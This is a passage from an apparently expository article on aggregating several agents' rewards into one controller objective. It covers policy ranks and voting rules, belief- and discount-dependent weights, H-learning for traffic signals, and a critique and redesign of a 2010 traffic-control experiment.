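where $\mathcal{O}$ is the polytope, $R_i$ the agent's reward function and $\langle x, R_i\rangle$ its return from occupancy measure $x$. A rank of 0.8 means that the policy is at least as good for the agent as 80% of all policies. Multiplying the agent's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the order of the policies, so it leaves every rank as it was.

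With these ranks, we can apply voting rules to policies. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest total rank. Under approval voting, an agent approves of every policy whose rank is above some threshold, such as 0.9, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The max-quantile rule maximizes the lowest rank among the agents. When two roads share a green light, this rule gives each road half the green time, whichever column of the previous table we use.

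Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many agents there are and whatever they want, there is always a policy that every agent likes at least as much as a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of all policies. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least $1/e$ of the polytope's volume on each side. The policies that an agent likes exactly as much as the centroid form such a cut, so at least $1/e$ of all policies are no better than the centroid for that agent.

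This guarantee cannot be improved in general. Suppose there is a single state with three actions and three agents, each of whom wants to avoid a different action. The fairest policy uses each action a third of the time, and each agent ranks it at $(2/3)^2$, or 44%. With more actions and agents, the figure falls towards $1/e$. In the paper's own example, each agent wants a different action, but the equal split then has a rank of 56%, so the argument works only if the agents want to avoid actions.

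The centroid ignores the agents' preferences, so it may miss a policy that every agent ranks at 99%. To find the highest rank that a single policy can reach for every agent, the algorithm tries a value such as 60% and works out the return each agent would need. A linear program then checks whether any policy gives every agent at least its required return. If so, the algorithm tries a higher value, and if not, a lower one. Several policies may achieve the best value, so the algorithm picks the one with the highest total return, which ensures that the result is Pareto optimal.

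Ranks also rest on a hidden assumption, because the volumes depend on how the designers list the actions. Suppose they add a third light pattern that has the same effect as green for road B. Policies that favour road B now fill more of the polytope, so agent B's rank for an equal split falls from 50% to 25%. The max-quantile rule then evens out the ranks by cutting road A's share of green time from 50% to 29%, even though neither the junction nor the agents' wishes have changed.

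### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or having an incident, so there are $3^5 = 243$ states. The inspector can visit one warehouse per step, which returns it to normal, while the others may get worse. Every agent receives a penalty of 1 for each visit and a much larger penalty for incidents at the warehouses it cares about.

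The researchers put the agents on different scales by multiplying each agent's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of agents. With five agents, one agent's penalties could be 20 times as large as another's for the same incident. One version had five agents that each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten agents that each cared about a random subset of the warehouses.

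To compare the results, the researchers scaled each agent's return from 0, its worst possible return, to 1, its best. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, so it is low if any agent does very badly. The figures are averages over ten random set-ups.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
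|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian (maximin) | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, top 20% | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, top 10% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five agents, the utilitarian rule was by far the most unequal. It almost ignored one agent, so its Nash welfare was very low. The max-quantile rule treated the agents almost equally. With ten agents, several cared about the same warehouses, and the differences between the rules were smaller. The max-quantile rule was still the most equal, but Borda and both approval rules had higher Nash welfare.

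The experiment shows how badly a sum can perform when the scales are arbitrary, but not that ranks are better than a sum with well-chosen scales. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the unequal scales, and the researchers equalised the ranges only afterwards, before measuring the results. The experiment did not include the natural comparison, a sum of returns whose ranges were already equal.

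Computing the ranks is also slow. For each set-up, the researchers estimated the volumes from half a million random policies, which took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. They say that going beyond thousands of agents, states or actions will require better algorithms. By comparison, the four traffic signals have 43 million joint states.

### When the agents have different beliefs

Fixed weights can fail even if everyone agrees on the scales. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

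If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot follow this policy, because the colour does not affect either person's utility. It gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below one third, and splits the cake if her share is in between. At the two boundaries the robot could break ties by colour, but that would not give both of them 27 either.

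The solution is to let the weights change as the robot learns. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto optimal policy multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the whole cake. The robot also has to use each person's own beliefs to estimate what an action is worth to them. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

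In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet, and they cannot both be right about the odds. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from splitting the cake. This is a reason to doubt that a controller should aim for Pareto optimality by the agents' own beliefs. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. A traffic controller follows this view if it uses a single model of how cars move for all the agents, and it can then keep its weights fixed.

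### When the agents discount the future differently

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) finds a similar problem when time preferences differ. The example is a person who can either work or play each day, but it could equally be two agents who share a controller. Play gives a reward of 0.5 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the total values of four plans are as follows.

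| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the controller faces the same choice with the same weights, so it chooses to play for another day. It puts off work forever and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this kind of conflict in general. If the agents' discount factors can differ, no overall ranking can satisfy the expected utility axioms, stay consistent over time, be indifferent whenever all the agents are, and give every agent some influence. Fixed weights do work when all the agents have the same discount factor.

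The controller can fix this by multiplying each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor at every step. After the first day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing one more day first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so the controller sticks to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number for each agent.

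However, an impatient agent soon loses its influence. After ten steps, the weight on play is only about 0.3% of the weight on work. The controller also keeps following the agents' first-day preferences, even if those preferences change. Pitis suggests letting old weights fade by mixing in some of the agents' current weights at every step. In a variant of the example where the person gradually comes to prefer occasional play, one such mixture gives the first day's planner 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 and still adapts to the new preference later.

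Another solution is to value future rewards in the same way for everyone. Natarajan and colleagues do this by having the controller maximise average reward. This makes their fixed weights consistent over time, but an operator who cares mainly about the next few minutes gets a controller that gives far more weight to later rewards than they would.

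## Computing the controller's policy and testing it

Once the rewards are on a common scale and the weights are chosen, the joint objective is an ordinary reward for a single decision-maker. To find a policy that maximises it, Natarajan and colleagues use H-learning, a reinforcement learning method for average rewards. The controller starts without a model of how traffic responds to the lights. It tries joint actions in the simulator, counts how often each state follows, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities.

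### How the controller learns

For every joint state $s$, the controller stores a vector $\mathbf{h}(s)$ with one value for each agent. It also stores a vector $\boldsymbol{\rho}$ of the agents' average rewards per step. The controller tries to maximise the weighted gain, $w \cdot \boldsymbol{\rho}$, which is the average of the joint objective per step.

1. For every joint action, compute the vector $\mathbf{q}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{r}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{h}(s')$. The greedy action $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the one with the highest weighted sum $w \cdot \mathbf{q}(s,\mathbf{a})$.
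2. Take an action, which need not be the greedy one, and use the state $s'$ that follows to update the estimate of $p$.
3. If the action was greedy, adjust the averages: $\boldsymbol{\rho} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\boldsymbol{\rho} + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{r}(s,\mathbf{a}) - \mathbf{h}(s) + \mathbf{h}(s')\big)$, where $\alpha$ sets how far one step can move them.
4. Replace the stored values: $\mathbf{h}(s) \leftarrow \mathbf{q}(s,\mathbf{a}^*) - \boldsymbol{\rho}$.

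Suppose there are two signals. Signal 1 has a long queue and a reward of −1, and signal 2 has a short queue and a reward of 1. Signal 1 can release its cars towards signal 2 or hold them. The current rewards are the same either way, so the choice depends only on the expected value of the next state.

| Joint action | Next value, signal 1 | Next value, signal 2 | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
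|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hold | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, the controller releases the cars. Suppose the stored averages are $(0.2, 0.4)$, the current state's old value is $(1, 0)$, the next state's value is $(2.5, -0.5)$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. This step's estimate of the averages is $(-1,1) - (1,0) + (2.5,-0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)$, so the stored averages become $(0.23, 0.41)$. The current state's new value is $(-1,1) + (3,-1) - (0.23, 0.41) = (1.77, -0.41)$.

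Natarajan and colleagues list the rule for the averages after the rule for the values, but the rule for the averages has to use the state's old value. With the new value, the adjustments to $\boldsymbol{\rho}$ would cancel out over time once the transition estimates were right, and the algorithm would never learn $\boldsymbol{\rho}$.

The vectors do not change what the controller does while the weights stay fixed, because multiplying each rule by $w$ gives ordinary H-learning on the summed reward, with the same greedy actions. They help when the weights change, because the controller can immediately compute how its present policy scores under the new ones. The vector method comes from *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005). It stores a limited number of policies, starts from a suitable one whenever the weights change, and improves it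 from there. In the paper's two test problems, one of them network routing, a small number of stored policies covered the possible weights well.

A controller that always takes the greedy action might never discover that another action is better. In the traffic experiment, the controller therefore picks actions by the Boltzmann formula, which gives every action some chance of being chosen. In *Auto-Exploratory Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Ok and Tadepalli describe a version of H-learning that always acts greedily but still explores unfamiliar states, and report that it learned better than H-learning with random exploration.

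### The size of the joint problem

These rules need an entry for every joint state and a model of every joint action. The four signals have about 43 million joint states and 256 joint actions, so the controller would have to estimate the consequences of about 11 billion state-action pairs. A record of 16,000 steps covers at most 0.04% of the joint states.

The crudest way to shrink the problem is to assume that each signal's queues depend only on its own light. The controller then needs only $4 \times 81 \times 4 = 1{,}296$ entries. But under this assumption the signals do not affect one another, so each picks its own best action whatever positive weights are used, and the controller is equivalent to four independent learners.

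As a compromise, each signal's policy can depend on its neighbours' queues as well as its own. The 2010 network forms a square, so every signal has two direct neighbours and its policy must cover $81^3$, or about 531,000, states. A table of that size is manageable, but choosing a signal's action still requires predicting what its neighbours will do.

Larger road networks rule out tables. Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoordLight* that early reinforcement learning systems used one decision-maker for all intersections, so the number of joint states and actions grew exponentially and gathering the data caused delays. Their system handles up to 196 intersections. Each signal chooses its own light using a neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour's state and actions. In simulations of three real road networks, average travel times were consistently shorter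 than with the learning-based systems they compared it with.

Many current systems are centralised only during training. *HONEST-CAV* (2026) divides multi-agent signal control into methods that centralise both training and execution and methods that centralise only training. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses the second approach. During training, a component called the critic receives data from the whole network and estimates how each local action affects it. In use, each signal receives only data on its own traffic and a summary of its direct neighbours' traffic.

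These systems often use the same kind of summed objective as in 2010. *CROSS* (2026) maximises the unweighted total of the intersections' discounted rewards, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Traffic Signal Control based on Interpretable Influence Mechanism* (2024) defines the whole network's reward as a weighted sum. Designers wrote the individual rewards by hand, but inferred rewards could replace them. The central controller would then exist mainly during training, as a common objective that the separate signals learn to maximise.

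### Which policies a weighted sum can reach

Maximising a weighted sum restricts which policies the controller is likely to find, even with unlimited computing power. Each joint policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the agents' average rewards. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that these points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. For any weights, some corner maximises the sum, so the controller never needs to randomise. The proof assumes a finite system that, under any fixed policy, ends up in a single group of states it keeps returning to.

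*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses a small example with one state, three actions and two agents to show what the corners leave out.

| Action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

If the controller has to repeat the same action forever, the third action is Pareto optimal, because each of the others is worse for at least one agent. But no choice of weights gives it the highest score. When the weights add up to 1, the third action always scores 1, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5.

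This is a defect of weighted sums only if the controller can't vary its actions. Alternating between the first and second actions, or choosing between them by a fair coin toss, gives each agent 1.5 on average, which is more than either gets from the third. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, that for tasks of fixed length every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for some positive weights if policies can be random, whereas some maximise no such sum if policies must be deterministic.

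A policy that maximises the sum may still tie with many others. With equal weights, every mixture of the first two actions totals 1.5, including the one that always favours agent 1. With any other weights, the controller gives everything to one agent, so no choice of weights singles out an even split. The same problem arose with the two roads that shared a green light, where the sum gave road A either all the green time or none of it unless the weights gave every split the same total.

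Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from what each agent could get if the controller served it alone. When road A has green for a share $x$ of the time, agent A falls short of its best by $1-x$ and agent B by $1.5x$. With equal weights, the best compromise is $x = 0.4$, where the two shortfalls are equal. Weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B split the green time evenly. The designers can reach any other division by changing the weights, though the result still depends on the scales of the rewards.

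However, this objective no longer adds up step by step, so the controller cannot maximise it with the H-learning rules. Luo and Pappas show that for any objective that improves whenever one agent gains and none loses, the best policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are agents, so four signals need at most four policies.

*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but changes the weights during learning to steer the average rewards towards a target. Suppose the designers of the three-action example want both agents to average at least 1.2, and the averages so far are 2 and 0.5. The algorithm puts all the weight on agent 2 until its average catches up.

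Mixing joint policies also requires the agents to coordinate their random choices. In the driving game, each driver averages 3 if a single coin toss decides which one goes and which one stops, but 2.5 if they toss separate coins, because sometimes both go. Traffic signals that set their lights separately would need a common clock or a shared random number to do this.

### The 2010 traffic experiment

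Natarajan and colleagues built a simulator of the four intersections. Cars appear at random places with random destinations and drive at constant speed along a shortest route. The agents follow the hand-written rules. The researchers generated about 15,000 state-action pairs for each signal and inferred the rewards with the linear program.

They first measured how often the learner's policy matched the rules. Agreement rose with the number of training examples up to about 8,000, then fell. They attribute the fall to the learner improving on the rules.

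For the main comparison, Natarajan and colleagues used 16,000 examples, rewards inferred with the L1 penalty, and H-learning with Boltzmann action selection. They measured the number of vehicles at the intersections, averaged over 20 time steps. At first the learner performed much like the rules. Later, the number of vehicles increased drastically under the rules but stayed nearly constant under the learner. They write that the experiment "proves conclusively" that the learner can improve on the expert as well as imitate it. In their shorter account, they claim only that the learner improves on the expert "in some cases".

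### Why the comparison is inconclusive

The result shows that this learner cleared traffic better than these rules in this simulator, but the rules were easy to beat. As long as traffic for the first pattern is high, the list shows only that pattern. The highest reading is "high", so a side street with a hundred waiting cars gets the same reading as one that has just crossed the threshold. On a busy enough road, the other queues can grow without limit.

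A signal that chose its patterns at random would avoid this. Each pattern would be green a quarter of the time, which keeps the queues bounded if no pattern needs more. The learner's policy was close to random in the states listed in the shorter account. Each row below gives the traffic for patterns 1 to 4 in order.

| Traffic for patterns 1–4 | Pattern the rules choose | Learner's listed probabilities |
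|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low, high | 4 | Pattern 4: 0.30 |
| Medium, low, low, medium | 1 | Pattern 1: 0.30; pattern 4: 0.30 |
| Medium, medium, low, medium | 1 | Pattern 1: 0.30; pattern 2: 0.20; pattern 4: 0.20 |
| High, medium, high, low | 1 | Pattern 1: 0.43; pattern 3: 0.27 |
| High, high, medium, low | 1 | Pattern 1: 0.37; pattern 3: 0.27 |

A random choice would give each pattern a probability of 0.25. The probabilities listed in the third row add up to 0.7, so if the signal has only these four options, the remaining 0.3 goes to pattern 3, the only one with low traffic. Natarajan and colleagues say that the learner does better because it rotates the signals while the rules favour one direction. Simple rotation might have produced much of the improvement without any inferred rewards.

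The table also gives reason to doubt that the controller coordinated the signals. Each row describes the queues at one signal, and the rules' choice always follows a single signal's list. The controller also has 16 individual actions in the shorter account, rather than 256 combinations. Both details are consistent with a controller that chose each light from that signal's own queues, which would make it the same as the four independent learners described above. Neither account explains how the controller handled the joint states, so this remains uncertain.

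Natarajan and colleagues also conclude that the learner found the correct reward function. The experiment cannot show this. The agents followed lists of rules that were not derived from a reward, so there is no correct function to compare with the inferred one. The number of vehicles also does not measure the agents' goals. The highway signals' rules put highway traffic ahead of other traffic, but the total counts every car equally. Almost any reward that penalises long queues might have led to a similar result.

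The falling agreement after 8,000 examples is weak evidence too. The inference program searches for rewards that make each recorded action the best one for its signal, so more examples should normally bring the learner closer to the rules. A departure from the rules might be an improvement, or it might come from errors in the inferred rewards or differences between the model used for inference and the simulated roads. Comparing the queues after 8,000 and 16,000 examples would help distinguish these explanations, because if the departures are improvements, agreement should fall only where the queues get shorter.

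Finally, the learner had an advantage over the rules because it could practise in the simulator, whereas nobody adjusted the rules in the same way. Natarajan and colleagues name this exploration in the simulator as the key reason for the learner's success.

### A fair test with four arms

A better test starts with agents whose true rewards the experimenters know. They could give each simulated signal a reward based on minutes of delay and let it learn to pursue that reward by itself. They would then record the signals' behaviour, infer rewards from it, and compare four arrangements.

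| Arm | Who chooses the actions | What they maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agents | Each agent for itself | Its true reward |
| Independent learners | A separate learner for each agent | That agent's inferred reward |
| Controller on inferred rewards | One controller | The weighted sum of inferred rewards |
| Controller on true rewards | One controller | The weighted sum of true rewards |

The experimenters score every arm by the weighted sum of true rewards. The difference in score between the independent learners and the observed agents measures the effect of relearning without coordination. If the learners do better, the observed agents were making mistakes, and part of any later gain comes from correcting those mistakes. If the learners do worse, the inferred rewards may be misleading, or the learners may have settled into a worse equilibrium.

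The next difference is between the controller using inferred rewards and the independent learners. Both use the same rewards, so this difference isolates the benefit of central control. Comparison with a controller using the true rewards shows how much performance the inferred-reward controller loses to errors in those rewards, including errors in their relative scales.

The driving game illustrates why all four arms are necessary. Suppose A always goes, B always stops, and the independent learners settle on the same behaviour. The table gives the true totals when the inference step recovers only that A prefers going and B prefers stopping, and when it recovers the game's full reward table.

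| Arm | Only the observed preferences recovered | All the rewards recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agents | 6 | 6 |
| Independent learners | 6 | 6 |
| Controller on inferred rewards | 6 | 8 |
| Controller on true rewards | 8 | 8 |

In the first case, comparing the controller with the observed agents would suggest that coordination has no benefit. Computing the controller's policy from the true rewards shows that a gain of 2 was available and that the inference step lost it.

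The learners in the last three arms should see the same information, practise for the same time and select actions in the same way, so that the effects of randomisation are not mistaken for those of coordination. The experimenters should repeat each arm with fresh traffic and different random seeds. They should also include simple alternatives: random lights, a fixed cycle, and max-pressure control, a standard rule that balances queues between intersections. If a fixed cycle does as well as the controller that uses inferred rewards, those rewards have contributed little.

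The experimenters can also start with two signals, which have only 6,561 joint states and 16 joint actions, or about 105,000 combinations. A computer can solve a problem of that size exactly, given a model of the traffic. With four signals, even the controller trained on true rewards has only an approximate policy, so a poor result might reflect bad learning rather than a bad objective. If the controller trained on inferred rewards beats the one trained on true rewards by more than chance would explain, the learning has failed somewhere.

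Several other patterns should make the experimenters suspicious:

- The inferred total rises while the true total falls. The controller is then exploiting errors in the rewards.
- The controller and the independent learners choose the same actions everywhere, which means that the controller is not coordinating.
- The result changes when the experimenters alter the penalty or the bound in the inference program, although the inferred rewards still explain the record.
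- The controller spends much of its time in situations that the record never contained, where the inferred rewards have the least support.
- One agent's return collapses while the total improves.

The last pattern has already appeared in a traffic simulation, where a signal that Korecki and colleagues trained to minimise stops left the cars on one road waiting forever. They then adjusted stops and waiting time to a similar scale and trained another signal on an equally weighted combination of the two. It ended up with nearly the same outcome, with almost no stops and very long waits. The experimenters should therefore report each agent's return and the longest wait along with the total, and count cars that cannot enter the network because the road is full.

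### Later studies that run part of the test

Studies often compare observed agents with learners trained on inferred rewards. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) infers a reward for each robot in a team, trains each robot's policy on its own inferred reward, and scores the policies on the true rewards. Adding rotated and reflected copies of the demonstrations let the robots learn effective policies from fewer examples. The paper tests the method on three simulated tasks, with four amounts of data and five random seeds, and also tries it on physical robots. The experiment resembles the arm with independent learners, but it has no controller maximising a sum of rewards. The method's theory also assumes that the demonstrations are jointly optimal for one reward, which would not be true of uncoordinated agents.

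Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen experiment came closer to comparing inferred rewards with true rewards under a common objective, but their AI partner controlled only one of the two chefs.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the two controller arms, one using inferred rewards and the other true rewards, on traffic signals. It trains the signals in one simulator and tests them in a second, which stands in for the real world. In one set of tests, the second simulator scores the signals by a hidden objective that gives different weights to factors such as delay, emissions, safety and fairness. Reward inference estimates these weights from the total scores of trial runs, then retrains the signals on the estimate. The paper compares the retrained signals with signals trained directly on the true objective.

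The three methods tried for this problem, including reward inference, generally recovered less of the loss than the best methods did for delayed or restricted light changes. Reward inference never did worse than the original signals, but only because it keeps the original policy as a candidate and deploys whichever policy scores best in the second simulator. A central controller could use the same safeguard by returning to the agents' observed behaviour whenever the new policy performs worse, but this requires a measure of success other than the inferred rewards. The traffic study also learns weights from scores, which is easier than learning them from behaviour, and its hidden objective belongs to the whole network rather than to several agents with different interests.

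Their other tests show why a controller should be tested under changed conditions before anyone relies on it. Across ten networks of 1 to 16 signals, performance fell when sensors were faulty, when drivers behaved differently, and when the lights responded late. It also fell in the four networks where the lights could not always change in the requested order. Late responses reduced performance the most, but they were among the easiest problems to correct, by having each signal predict what the traffic would look like when its command took effect.
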